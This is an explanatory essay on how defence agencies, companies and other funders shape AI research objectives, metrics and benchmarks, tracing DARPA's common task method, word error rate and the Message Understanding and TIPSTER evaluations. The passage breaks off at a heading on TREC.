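# How Funders Shape the Objectives and Benchmarks of AI Research

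## What is a benchmark, and how can a funder influence one?

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a standard test with a fixed task, dataset and scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems such as speech recognisers, translation programs, image classifiers and chatbots. Developers use the scores to choose between methods, advertise products and seek funding. Regulators have begun to use benchmarks too. Under the European Union's AI Act, they help determine which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 critical studies and concluded that benchmarks influence models as well as measure them, because developers train and adjust their models with the tests in mind.

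A benchmark's funder pays for the recordings, photographs or questions it uses, the people who write down the right answers, and the body that does the scoring. The funder may be a grant agency, a company, an investor, a customer or a philanthropy. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces modern benchmarking to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, adopted the common task method, in which a sponsor sets a task and a neutral party scores all entrants on hidden data.

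### Objective, dataset and metric

Most current AI systems learn from examples rather than hand-written rules. Programmers set up a model, which is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers a little at a time to raise or lower a quantity called the objective. For a speech recogniser, the objective might be the probability that the model assigns to the correct transcript of each recording, which training raises.

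The examples make up a dataset. Researchers usually split it into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which they hold back. As Hardt (2025) describes it in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, researchers can do whatever they like with the training set, and then their models compete on the test set. Without the split, a model could get a perfect score by memorising the answers and still be useless on new examples.

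The contents of a dataset matter as much as how it is split. *Datasets*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes TIMIT, a speech collection that DARPA paid for. Of its 630 speakers, 70% were men, 92% were White, and most worked for the electronics company Texas Instruments. A speech recogniser could score well on TIMIT and still do badly on many other voices.

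The metric is the rule that turns a system's outputs on the test into a number. In the simplest cases it is an average:

score = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of test items, xᵢ is one item, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to it, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ is the penalty for any difference between the two answers. If the task is to read handwritten digits, ℓ is 0 for the right digit and 1 for a wrong one, so the score is the share of digits that the model misreads.

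Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for such a score to be a fair estimate of performance on new material of the same kind: the test data must be independent of the models, the items must be independent draws from a single source, and there must be enough of them. Small departures from these conditions can make the estimate badly wrong. *Datasets* recounts how Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, by about five years' worth of progress, yet the order of the models hardly changed. Benchmarks seem to rank systems more reliably than they measure how well each one performs.

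The metric and the objective need not be the same quantity. A speech recogniser's errors come in whole words, so a tiny adjustment to the model usually leaves the error count where it was, and training has nothing to follow. Developers therefore train on something smoother and hope that the error count comes down with it. A sponsor typically fixes the metric and leaves the choice of objective to the researchers. (The two can sit much closer together in the later training of chatbots, where a test's pass or fail can itself serve as the reward signal.)

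### Word error rate

Speech recognition has a metric simple enough to work out by hand, the word error rate. *Too Good to Be True* (2026), a study of speech enhancement, still describes it as the most common measure of a recogniser's performance. A person first writes out what the speaker said, and this transcript is the reference. The scorer then finds the smallest number of single-word changes that separates the system's output from the reference. A substitution is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is an extra one. The formula is:

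word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

Suppose the speaker said "send the blue truck north", and two systems transcribed it.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | send | the | blue | truck | north | |
| System A | send | a (substitution) | blue | truck | (deletion) | 2 |
| System B | send | (deletion) | blue | trucks (substitution) | north | 2 |

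Both systems score 2/5, or 40%, but only B kept the direction. A sponsor who wants to know where vehicles are going can use B's transcript but not A's, and would want a metric that reflects this. A metric that gave five penalty points for a wrong direction and one for any other error would give A six points and B two. A sponsor who counts vehicles would object to B's transcript, because it turned one truck into several. If the five-point penalty applied to wrong quantities instead, A would get two points and B six for the same transcripts.

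The rate can also pass 100%, because insertions have no upper limit. If the speaker said "go north" and the system wrote "go on up to the north", the system inserted four words into a two-word reference, so the rate is 200%.

Researchers have long known that word error rate gives every error the same weight. Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* that hearing "Patrick" as "Patricia" counts the same as hearing it as "playing". They also measured how much the choice of metric changes the apparent size of an improvement. When they added a second language model to reorder a French recogniser's candidate transcripts, the word error rate fell from 15.45% to 13.24%, a relative gain of 14.3%, but two measures of meaning improved by only 8% to 9%. Word error rate correlated strongly with their measures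 of spelling and grammar, and less strongly, at about 0.72, with a measure of whole-sentence meaning.

The gap can be dangerous in medicine. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) give the example of "there is some extra bleeding" transcribed with "isn't" for "is". One wrong word in five is an error rate of 20%, half that of either truck transcript. They had two clinicians rate 298 faulty transcripts of patients' speech by how much each error would change their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate tracked the ratings poorly, as did the other automatic metrics they tried. The clinicians initially agreed on only 79% of cases, however, so their ratings were also an imperfect standard. The proposed replacement, a language model that grades the clinical effect of each error, reached 90% accuracy. Both lead authors work for Ufonia, a company whose automated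 agent talks to patients after cataract surgery. Their employer's product needs the kind of metric they propose, but that does not invalidate their criticism of word error rate.

Other uses need different scoring rules. In live captioning, confusing two speakers matters little because the viewer can usually see who is talking. Someone who wants a summary of a meeting cares about the meaning, not filler words. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) discusses both cases and concludes that no single metric is ideal for transcribing meetings. Mathematics alone can't determine which metric to use, and a funder is often in a position to choose.

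### Who the funders are and what they can do

Defence and intelligence agencies pay for capabilities that their own services need. Civilian science agencies, such as the US National Science Foundation, fund work that academics largely propose themselves. Companies pay their own researchers and sometimes outside ones. Investors expect a return on their capital, while customers, including governments, pay for finished products. Philanthropies fund purposes they choose themselves.

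*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that public and non-profit funders supported 36% of machine learning papers and large technology companies supported 10%, while 53% were listed as unfunded. Such figures probably understate the companies' share, since researchers on a company's payroll have no reason to list their employer as a funder.

A funder can influence a benchmark, or the work that goes into beating one, through at least seven channels:

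- Commissioning a task: IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, built a programme called MATERIAL around searching foreign-language material in English, according to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.
- Paying for data and scoring: for one programme that involved speech recognition, IARPA gave its teams 40 to 80 hours of transcribed speech in each language, and paid for evaluation as well.
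- Tying grants to scores: a funder can renew the teams whose numbers improve and drop the others.
- Supplying computing power or private data: the film company Netflix released about 100 million customer ratings with a $1 million prize for predicting the missing ones, and, as *Datasets* recounts, academics worked on the problem for years afterwards.
- Employing the researchers: *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Microsoft Research Asia on 612 conference papers and Zhejiang University, its highest academic entry, on 321.
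- Buying the product: the US government was using benchmark programs to choose which computers to buy well before AI researchers adopted the idea, according to Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*.
- Setting an example: many research groups joined sponsored speech and language evaluations without any funding, as Liberman (2018), in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, recalls, because taking part had become so valuable.

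Raji and colleagues' definition of a benchmark requires that a community of researchers has adopted it as a shared framework. A sponsor can pay for the data and the scoring, but it cannot buy that adoption. Once researchers do adopt the benchmark, people who have never applied to the sponsor for funding spend their time on its problem, which makes the sponsor's influence hard to measure from its budget.

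In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) wanted governments to use several of these channels deliberately, by paying for missing datasets, hosting competitions and improving methods of assessment. They predicted that private funders would otherwise create measures to suit narrow commercial interests. Clark himself worked at an AI developer, Anthropic, when he wrote this.

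### Steering and selection

Suppose a company funds a laboratory, which then publishes a string of papers on the company's favourite task. This is steering if the laboratory would otherwise have worked on something else, and selection if the company funded it because it liked the work the laboratory was already doing on that task. The publication lists may look identical in both cases.

A funder may do harm just by selecting researchers who already use the measure it prefers. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) shows how, with a case from cardiology. Around 1980, heart specialists disagreed about how to test drugs against irregular heartbeats. A cautious group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Others, among them Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, counted irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Manufacturers funded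 researchers who already used the quick measure. Those researchers published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and the quick measure became the default even among people who took no industry money. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. A large trial later found that the drugs sharply raised the risk of death.

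Holman and Bruner note that Morganroth held the same views before and after he worked with industry. To check that money could influence a field without swaying individual researchers, they built a simulation of 20 honest researchers choosing between two treatments, one of which worked 50% of the time and the other 45%. Each researcher had a slightly different way of judging success. A company paid for extra trials by anyone whose method favored the worse treatment by more than a set margin, and newcomers tended to learn their methods from the most productive researchers. The more the company spent, the less often the community settled on the better treatment. The company had no influence if all the researchers began with the same method, because it could not select among them.

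So a funder can steer a field by choosing which researchers to support, even if it changes no one's mind. Word error rate stands in for a transcript's usefulness much as a count of irregular heartbeats stood in for survival, and AI researchers also disagree about which measures to trust. Asking each researcher whether money changed their mind would not settle whether funding had steered the field, because they could all truthfully answer no.

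### Three grades of evidence

Documents that show a funder's intent are the easiest evidence to find. IARPA records that, for the programme with the transcribed speech, it hired MIT Lincoln Laboratory to find out how good existing systems were, so that it could set score thresholds for its teams, and assigned NIST to develop the metric. In 2020 NIST ran a speech recognition contest open to anyone, a smaller offshoot of MATERIAL, and expected the abilities it tested to eventually serve that programme. Such documents show what a funder wanted and what it paid for, but not whether researchers would have done the same work anyway.

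A statistical association goes a step further by showing that funding and outcomes are correlated across many cases. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* reports the correlation stated in its title, over a period in which the industry-funded share of papers at leading AI conferences grew from 0.6% in 1998 to 9% in 2022. The funding may have made the papers more influential, but companies may also have chosen authors who were already widely cited, or funding and citations may both have followed a fashionable topic.

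The strongest evidence of a funder's effect comes from comparing similar scientists, only some of whom got the money. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, studied the US National Institutes of Health, which sets aside roughly $2–3 million at a time for research on narrow topics. He compared scientists whose proposals were of equal quality but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the agency's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers moved closer to the agency's topic, but this steering effect faded after four to five years. Myers also estimated that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to change direction by 30%, more than any of the agency's common grants provides. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, adds that targeted grants may still be worth the extra cost because they attract more productive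 scientists, which is another example of selection.

Persuading AI researchers to change topics may cost funders less than persuading biologists. Someone who already trains speech models can download a new dataset in an afternoon, whereas a biologist may need a new laboratory. This is a guess, and Myers's figures should not be applied to AI without a similar comparison.

*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of grant competition that the US Air Force ran at the same time. In one, the Air Force specified the product it wanted, while in the other, open kind, firms proposed their own ideas. Open awards led to more commercial innovation and more military use of the technology. Awards for specified products had no positive effect on new technology and left firms more locked into the programme. Howell and colleagues also present evidence that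 openness itself made a difference, beyond attracting different firms. A benchmark falls somewhere between the two designs, since the sponsor sets the goal and entrants choose how to reach it.

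## Why did US defence funders start paying for measured scores?

For about 25 years, the US defence department paid for AI research without measuring much of what it got. Its research agency, founded in 1958 as ARPA and later renamed DARPA, began tying speech research to test scores in the mid-1980s. By then, critics had publicly attacked the field, and an expensive speech programme had ended in a dispute over whether it had worked. Officials who still wanted machines that could transcribe and translate needed evidence of progress that did not depend on the researchers' own claims.

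### Funding people

J.C.R. Licklider, who ran ARPA's computing office from 1962 to 1964, had the motto "Fund people, not projects!" In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research based on archives and 45 interviews, Koch and Peterson (2024) give a $2.2 million grant to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1963, worth over $20 million in 2023, as the first big example of his approach. They write that much of it went to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) suggests that AI received a smaller share, about a third of the $2.3 million annual budget of MIT's main ARPA computing project, with few specific objectives. Stanford and Carnegie Mellon University also received large grants with few conditions.

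ARPA's grantees helped set its agenda. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford researcher quoted by Koch and Peterson, remembered 20 or 30 of them meeting for a few days to talk science and help the agency plan its next year or two of projects. In 1969 Congress restricted the defence department to research of direct military use, and researchers then had to explain what their work could do for the armed forces. By Feigenbaum's account, they knew so little about the military that ARPA staff wrote the justifications and attached them to the proposals, and the researchers never saw them.

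Some programme managers in the 1980s still lacked the expertise to judge the work they were funding. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, they watched speakers for signs of nervousness and watched how the other grantees reacted. But the grantees had an understanding that they would not embarrass one another in front of the manager.

### Pierce's criticisms

John Pierce was hard to dismiss as an outsider, because he was a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the team that built the first transistor. In 1966 he chaired a committee on machine translation, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC. According to *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022), the committee concluded that the United States already had enough human translators to meet demand. It also found that readers took longer over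 machine translations and understood less of them, even after an editor had corrected the text, and that the editing pushed the cost above that of ordinary human translation.

ALPAC supported linguistics as a science and recommended spending on tools for human translators and on ways to measure translation quality. But funders responded mostly to its criticism. US funding for machine translation fell to zero for more than 20 years, according to *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works* (Liberman, 2015). Cieri and colleagues quote a milder verdict, that ALPAC "virtually ended" the research for more than a decade.

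Pierce was harsher about speech recognition. In a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, he argued that a machine could not type whatever it heard unless it knew the language about as well as a native speaker. He compared the field's appeal to funders to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. He also wrote that a typical researcher spent a lot of time and money on an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and that nobody learned anything definite from it: "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." Better tests could at least show whether a system had failed and by how much, even if they could not make speech recognition possible.

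### A target without an agreed test

DARPA returned to speech in 1971, when Lawrence Roberts, head of its computing office, began the Speech Understanding Research programme against the advice of a committee that Pierce chaired. Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Licklider, reduced this to 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and hoped to continue for another five.

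The programme had numerical goals from the start. A system had to keep errors of meaning below 10% while using about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020, *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*). Researchers could choose their own methods. At Carnegie Mellon, one team built HEARSAY, which combined separate sources of knowledge about language, while James Baker and Raj Reddy built DRAGON, which relied on statistics. A later system, HARPY, used DRAGON's approach with some ideas from HEARSAY.

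Alspector and Dietterich, whose article DARPA supported, write that HARPY surpassed the goals within five years, although its training and test recordings came from the same five speakers. The National Research Council says more cautiously that HARPY came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. Nobody had worked out the details of the test when the programme began, so researchers and officials could not agree on whether the programme had succeeded. One of the other systems was never tested. DARPA ended the programme instead of continuing it for the second five years. Licklider later said that the project had met its main objectives but that its demonstration had not been impressive enough to save it.

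The National Research Council attributes the careful rules of the 1980s to this dispute. Under those rules, DARPA's managers and the researchers they funded agreed in advance how to measure success. Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania who once headed linguistics research at Bell Labs, gives more weight to Pierce's criticism and describes the new scheme as a defence against the "glamour and deceit" Pierce had complained about. Both explanations may be right. Pierce had made speech research hard to defend, and the argument over HARPY had shown that a numerical target was little help without an agreed way to measure it.

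### Who had the idea, and when?

According to Liberman, the US government funded no research on speech recognition or machine translation from 1975 to 1986, and measured scores made it possible to start again. The National Research Council dates the return of large-scale speech funding to 1984, as part of DARPA's Strategic Computing initiative. Koch and Peterson put the initiative's cost at $1 billion and describe it as a response to Japan's plan to build supercomputers for AI. If the earlier date is right, funding returned before the scoring scheme, which Liberman, like Koch and Peterson, dates to 1985. Fear of Japan would then better explain why funding returned, and the scores would mainly help explain why it lasted.

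The same sources disagree about whose scheme it was. Koch and Peterson credit Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget who wanted to show a return on it quickly. In their account, Charles Wayne, who had just arrived from the National Security Agency, saw the potential of Sears's proposal and organised the first contest. Liberman, who later wrote a history of the field with Wayne, says the idea was Wayne's. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, also credit Wayne, but they repeat several anecdotes from Liberman's talk, so their account may not be independent. Koch and Peterson had heard Liberman's version and also interviewed DARPA managers, so their decision to credit Sears carries some weight. Perhaps Sears proposed the contest and Wayne turned it into a lasting way of running research.

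Parts of the idea predated both men's involvement. In the early 1960s, as Orr and Kang recount, Bell Labs researchers Highleyman and Kamentsky asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits. They put the 1,800 characters on punch cards, and Highleyman later offered copies to anyone who would pay for reproduction and postage. One published method for reading handwriting had reportedly been 78.4% accurate, but it scored 19.6% when Highleyman and Kamentsky tried it on their characters. Bledsoe, one of the method's inventors, then trained a system on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other ten, which was probably the first time anyone had split a dataset into training and test sets. No funder had asked for any of this work. Highleyman called the collection an incomplete and temporary standard.

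### How the common task method works

Liberman and Cieri and colleagues describe the method that DARPA settled on. In outline, it has five steps:

1. The sponsor consults researchers, defines a task and publishes a detailed plan for evaluating it.
2. NIST writes software that computes the score automatically, and publishes that as well.
3. Every team receives the same training data, along with a development set on which to check its progress.
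4. NIST holds back a separate evaluation set. At regular intervals, the teams run their systems on this new material and NIST scores the results.
5. The teams meet to compare scores. Each has to explain what it changed and how much the change helped, and they can also criticise the data or the metric before the next round.

The first two steps would have prevented much of the argument over HARPY. Requiring teams to explain their methods directly addressed Pierce's criticism, because even a team that did badly could find out why another had done well.

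Koch and Peterson write that under the original scheme, the winner of the contest got the grant. Cieri and colleagues describe a less drastic arrangement in later programmes, where several teams worked in parallel, competing and cooperating, until they reached the goals or spent the money. DARPA kept considerable power in both cases because it chose the problem and decided how to divide it into tasks that a team could realistically attempt.

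Orr and Kang see the method mainly as a way to restore trust. An official no longer had to take an engineer's word that the work was on track, and the engineer knew what result would keep the grant. People with no technical training could also follow the scores, which made the spending easier to defend to others in government.

### The contests of 1987 and 1988

Wayne's first contest, in 1987, had two entrants. Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon entered a system of rules that people had written from what they knew about language. BBN Technologies, a research company and long-standing defence contractor, entered a hidden Markov model, the same kind of statistical system as DRAGON.

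A hidden Markov model treats speech as a chain of chance events. The speaker has a meaning in mind, which leads to a sequence of words, then to a sequence of speech sounds, and finally to the recorded signal. The model learns the probabilities in this chain from training data. To recognise a new recording, it works backwards and looks for the most probable meaning. In Alspector and Dietterich's notation, with AS for the acoustic signal and M for a possible meaning:

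best M = argmax P(M | AS) = argmax P(AS | M) × P(M)

Here "argmax" means the M that gives the largest value. P(AS | M) is the probability of hearing this signal if the speaker meant M, and P(M) is the probability that someone would mean M, regardless of the signal. The formula comes from Bayes' theorem, which also divides by the probability of the signal. The formula can leave that out because it is the same for every M and doesn't change which one gives the largest value.

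Suppose a system has to choose between "the ship reached the pier" and "the ship reached the peer". The two sound identical, so P(AS | M) is the same for both. But people talk about ships reaching piers far more often, so P(M) is much higher for the first sentence, and the system chooses it without needing a hand-written rule about ships. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best candidate without scoring every possible sentence. More training data gives better estimates of the probabilities.

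BBN's system won narrowly in 1987, which Koch and Peterson say surprised everyone involved. The result might have been a fluke, but the next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical approach decisively beat the rule-based one. Linguists had dismissed hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering", according to John Makhoul, who helped to build BBN's system. Counting correct words was a crude measure, but Koch and Peterson argue that the contests settled a question that years of debate had not.

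Their account gives no scores, and Makhoul, one of their interviewees, was on the winning side. A narrow win by one system is also weak evidence that its approach is better, because the winning team may have just done a better job. The second contest is more convincing for that reason. The two camps were also less separate than the story suggests. Reddy, whose team entered the rule-based system, had worked on DRAGON with Baker more than a decade earlier.

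### How the test became a daily habit

Neither sceptics nor researchers liked the scheme at first. Sceptics who agreed with Pierce told Liberman's colleagues, in effect, that no measurement would turn water into gasoline. Researchers complained that it was "like being in first grade again", because they were told exactly what to do and then tested over and over. Liberman says the scheme worked despite these objections.

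One of several reasons he gives is that funders could see progress from year to year and so kept paying. Another is that the scoring software was automatic and public, so researchers did not have to wait for NIST. People who had objected to two tests a year began testing themselves every hour. They could change one part of a system, run it on the development set, keep the change if the score improved, and then try another. Engineers call this hill climbing, because each step goes uphill from where the last one ended.

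Most improvements were small. Liberman says a 1% gain was a reason to open the champagne, and that error rates usually fell by a fixed percentage each year until they levelled off. At 10% a year, an error rate of 40% would fall to 36% after one year and to about 20% after six or seven. Progress could also stop for long periods. On Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, systems had stalled at word error rates of 20% to 30% around 2000.

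The annual evaluations soon drew in groups that were not DARPA contractors. The National Research Council names AT&T, Cambridge University and LIMSI, a French laboratory. For the price of explaining its own methods, a newcomer got recordings, a trustworthy score and an explanation of how the best systems worked. Every participant quickly adopted the most successful techniques, which then moved into commercial products. (Some critics thought that this also narrowed the range of approaches.)

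The recordings alone were a strong reason to join. Liberman and a colleague wrote in 1993 that "not even the largest companies can easily afford enough" data, and that small companies and universities risked being shut out. By then, DARPA had paid to set up the Linguistic Data Consortium, which opened at the University of Pennsylvania in 1992 to collect and distribute language data. DARPA required the consortium to become self-supporting through fees. Thirty years later, Cieri and colleagues at the consortium counted more than 900 datasets in its catalogue.

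Liberman illustrates the change in habits with two conferences. At a 1983 meeting on language processing, none of the 34 presentations used a published dataset or a formal metric. At another in 2010, all 274 used published data and evaluation methods. The conferences differed, and one was specifically about applications, but that doesn't explain a shift as large as none to all.

The practice also spread to fields where DARPA did not run the contests. Koch and Peterson describe how Bell Labs researchers turned a NIST collection of handwritten digits into MNIST, one of the most famous datasets in machine learning, and how academic conferences began to hold competitions. A high score gradually became necessary but not sufficient for publication at the leading conferences. In the 1990s researchers still cared about other qualities. Many papers plotted accuracy against the number of training examples,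 which gave credit to methods that could learn from little data.

### Would statistical methods have won anyway?

Liberman made the strongest claim for the method in 2018, when he called the communities that formed around common tasks a critical part of AI's shift from hand-written rules to machine learning. He belongs to the consortium that DARPA founded to supply their data, so he has reason to think well of them. In his 2015 talk he also credited better statistics, faster computers and the growth of digital text, but thought the change in research culture was probably more important. AAAI, the main professional society for AI researchers, gives a similar account in its summary of the history he wrote with Wayne, crediting DARPA's goals, money and common task method as well as larger datasets and rapidly increasing computing power.

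There is a good case that statistical methods would have won without the contests. DRAGON was working by 1975. Baker and his wife Janet, who had developed the approach with him, then moved to IBM, where a group led by Frederick Jelinek kept improving statistical models of language after DARPA had left the field. The obstacle was speed, as the Bakers' program at IBM could recognise a 1,000-word vocabulary but needed about an hour to decode one sentence. Makhoul also blames weak computers and scarce data for the poor reputation of hidden Markov models before 1987. As computers became faster, IBM would presumably have had a usable system eventually, and its competitors would have noticed.

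But IBM's example also shows how slowly a good method can spread without a public test. Statistical recognisers had existed for more than ten years, and one had come closest to DARPA's targets, yet many specialists still did not take them seriously. The contests tested both approaches on the same recordings and required the winning team to explain its method. Liberman adds that the format favoured statistics, because when every system has to interpret the same ambiguous evidence, the task becomes a kind of gambling game in which a program that can weigh probabilities has an advantage.

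The growth of data also depended partly on DARPA. Transcribed speech was expensive to produce, and DARPA paid for much of what researchers shared. Faster chips, by contrast, would have arrived whatever the agency did, because many industries wanted them. Defence money had also helped the statistical approach long before the first contest. DARPA funded the programme that produced DRAGON, and the National Research Council reports that some scholars credit the theory of hidden Markov models to two researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the defence department. It is therefore easier to imagine this history without the contests than without defence funding.

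No similar field went without scored contests over the same years, so nobody can measure how much difference they made. Without the contests, statistical methods would probably have taken over speech recognition more slowly, and might have stayed longer inside a few companies that had no duty to explain them. When DARPA backed BBN, it selected an approach that was already well developed. It steered the groups that had been working on something else and changed course after seeing the scores.

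## Which tasks did defence and intelligence agencies choose?

Someone at a conference asked a Microsoft researcher why he worked on translation out of English when much of the field worked on translation into it. He suggested that the US government wanted to listen to what the rest of the world was saying. Microsoft, by contrast, hoped to sell products outside the English-speaking market. Each direction needs its own test material and judges, and a team that works on one gets no credit for the other.

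Defence and intelligence agencies often began with work their staff already did by hand, such as reading messages, searching archives or following foreign broadcasts. They then set a task that resembled the work and chose a metric for it. Their programme documents record many of these decisions, including a few the organisers later regretted.

### Naval messages and reports of terrorism

The Naval Ocean Systems Center, a US Navy laboratory in San Diego, ran the Message Understanding Conferences (MUCs) with DARPA's support. *Message Understanding Conference* (Grishman and Sundheim) reports that the laboratory wanted to encourage research on analysing military messages automatically. Groups could attend a conference only if they entered a system in its test.

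The first two conferences, in 1987 and 1989, used sanitised reports of naval sightings and battles. Hobbs, Appelt and colleagues describe the 1989 messages in *The TACITUS System* as short and full of jargon and misspellings. In 1987 each group chose its own output format, and there was no formal scoring. By 1989 the task was to fill in a template with ten slots for facts such as the type of event, who was responsible, and when and where it happened. Sundheim admits in *Overview of the Third Message Understanding Evaluation and Conference* that the 1989 test had only five messages and that its scoring was too crude for publicising the results to be wise.

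For the third conference, in 1991, the subject changed to terrorism in Latin America. The articles came from the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, a US government office that collected and translated foreign news. The organisers searched its database for articles that named one of nine countries and contained a word such as "bombing", "kidnap" or "hijack". They gave the teams 1,300 articles for training and tested 15 teams on 100 new ones.

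About half of the articles were irrelevant, and the systems had to work out which. The organisers wrote rules to pick out the incidents that would interest "a terrorism news analyst". The rules excluded ordinary crime, guerrilla warfare, old news and reports that did not mention the target. One practice article described how three armed men kidnapped a Colombian senator, Federico Estrada Velez, at a traffic light in Medellín. The correct template listed the date, the type of incident, the men, the senator and the city. It also named the group behind the kidnapping, the Extraditables, and marked their role as "claimed or admitted", because the group had telephoned the police and the media to take responsibility.

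Two numbers summarised how well a system did:

recall = correct slots / slots filled in the answer key

precision = correct slots / slots the system filled

If the answer key has ten filled slots, and a system fills eight of them and gets six right, its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%. Low recall means an analyst misses facts, while low precision means the analyst has to weed out false ones. A partly correct answer earned half a point, so a system that gave the location of the kidnapping as "Colombia" could get half the credit for that slot, although an analyst would learn very little from it.

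The best systems in 1991 found about 40–50% of the expected information (their recall), with a precision of 55–65%. The weaker of two human evaluators had 87% recall and 91% precision, but the two had also written the official answers, which gave them an advantage. Systems were much better at naming the type of incident, with 70–80% recall. No system could achieve high overall recall, even if it also produced many wrong answers, so an agency that wanted to miss nothing still needed people to read the articles.

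Sundheim concluded that the task was modelled too closely on the analyst's job. A system could extract an incident almost perfectly, then lose all credit for it by misapplying one of the relevance rules and discarding it. The score was then a poor measure of how well the system understood language, which was what the researchers wanted to assess.

DARPA gave money to roughly two-thirds of the 1991 teams, though sometimes only enough for travel and never more than half the cost of taking part. Participation typically required about a year of one person's work. With this modest funding, DARPA got 15 groups working on its problem. Grishman and Sundheim, who both helped to organise the conferences, say that the MUCs largely shaped research in this field, known as information extraction. They also mention several projects that were under way before the first conference, including one at New York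 University on medical records. The field therefore predates the MUCs, though they may have shifted its focus from medical text towards news.

### When the subject became business

The fifth conference, in 1993, changed its topic from terrorism to international joint ventures and the manufacture of electronic circuits, each in English and Japanese. The joint venture task had 47 slots and more than 40 pages of instructions. Most teams spent six months on it, and the best system reached 57% recall and 64% precision. Grishman and Sundheim recall that people then asked how many real applications could justify so much work.

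DARPA called a meeting in December 1993 to plan something more practical. One result was a simpler task, marking the names of people, organisations and places in articles from the *Wall Street Journal*. In 1995 most teams scored above 90% on both recall and precision, and the best reached 96% and 97% respectively. Companies turned a couple of these systems into products, and government agencies began building several into their own text-processing software. Performance on the harder task of filling in templates about changes of company executives was no better than before, though this time the teams had only a few weeks to prepare. The top result was 47% recall and 70% precision.

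The planners also worried that the contests rewarded shallow methods. In 1991 systems that analysed the grammar of sentences had done better than those that only looked for patterns of words. By 1995 most teams used layers of simple patterns, and their scores had become similar. With strong encouragement from DARPA, the planners proposed three tests of deeper understanding, but volunteers who tried marking up articles by hand had trouble with all three. Only one was kept, in which systems had to work out when two phrases, such as "Mr. James" and "he", referred to the same person or thing. Even experienced linguists found it very hard to write consistent rules for this. A sponsor may want to test a deeper ability but end up testing a shallower one because its right answers are easier to define.

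### What intelligence analysts needed from a search engine

In June 1989, just after the second MUC, DARPA proposed a larger programme called TIPSTER. According to NIST's *TIPSTER Text Program* (2000), DARPA, the Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) jointly funded and managed it. It covered information extraction and also document detection, which meant finding relevant documents in an archive or a stream of new messages.

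In *Focus of TIPSTER Phases I and II*, Altomari and Currier, who worked at the Defense Department, describe its analysts' problems with searching for documents. Analysts typed keywords into systems designed more than ten years earlier. They missed an unknown number of useful documents and had to read many useless ones. They also had to go through the whole list of results, because a good document was as likely to be at the end as at the beginning. Researchers could measure the first two problems as low recall and low precision, and could fix the third by ranking the results. Extraction was in a worse state. Merchant, in *TIPSTER Program Overview*, says people still did most of it by hand, with widely varying accuracy.

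To test search systems, DARPA needed a collection of documents, a list of questions and a record of which documents answered each one. Charles Wayne, the DARPA manager who had organised the first speech contest, asked Donna Harman of NIST to help. Harman's *Document Detection Data Preparation* explains how she matched all three parts to intelligence work. She wanted a very large and varied set of documents, like those an analyst might see, and left their errors in because real documents have errors too. She assumed the user would be a dedicated searcher, willing to read many documents and rewrite a query several times to avoid missing anything.

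The questions, or topics, came from people who used search systems. For one topic, civil disturbances, a relevant document had to give the location and nature of the disturbance, the protesters' political goals, and the identities of the protesters and the group suppressing them. Protests over economic grievances did not count. Other topics included genetic engineering and obituaries of prominent Americans who had died of cancer, so the tests were not all about security.

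Retired analysts decided which documents were relevant. Checking every document against every topic would have taken more than 100 million judgments, so NIST used a shortcut called pooling. It took the top 100 documents that each system found for a topic, removed the duplicates and gave the rest to one analyst. This still left an average of about 1,460 documents per topic. Recall was only an estimate, because nobody looked for relevant documents that every system had missed. Harman suspected that the lists of relevant documents were incomplete for topics with more than 300 of them, so later topics were narrower.

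### TREC and the web

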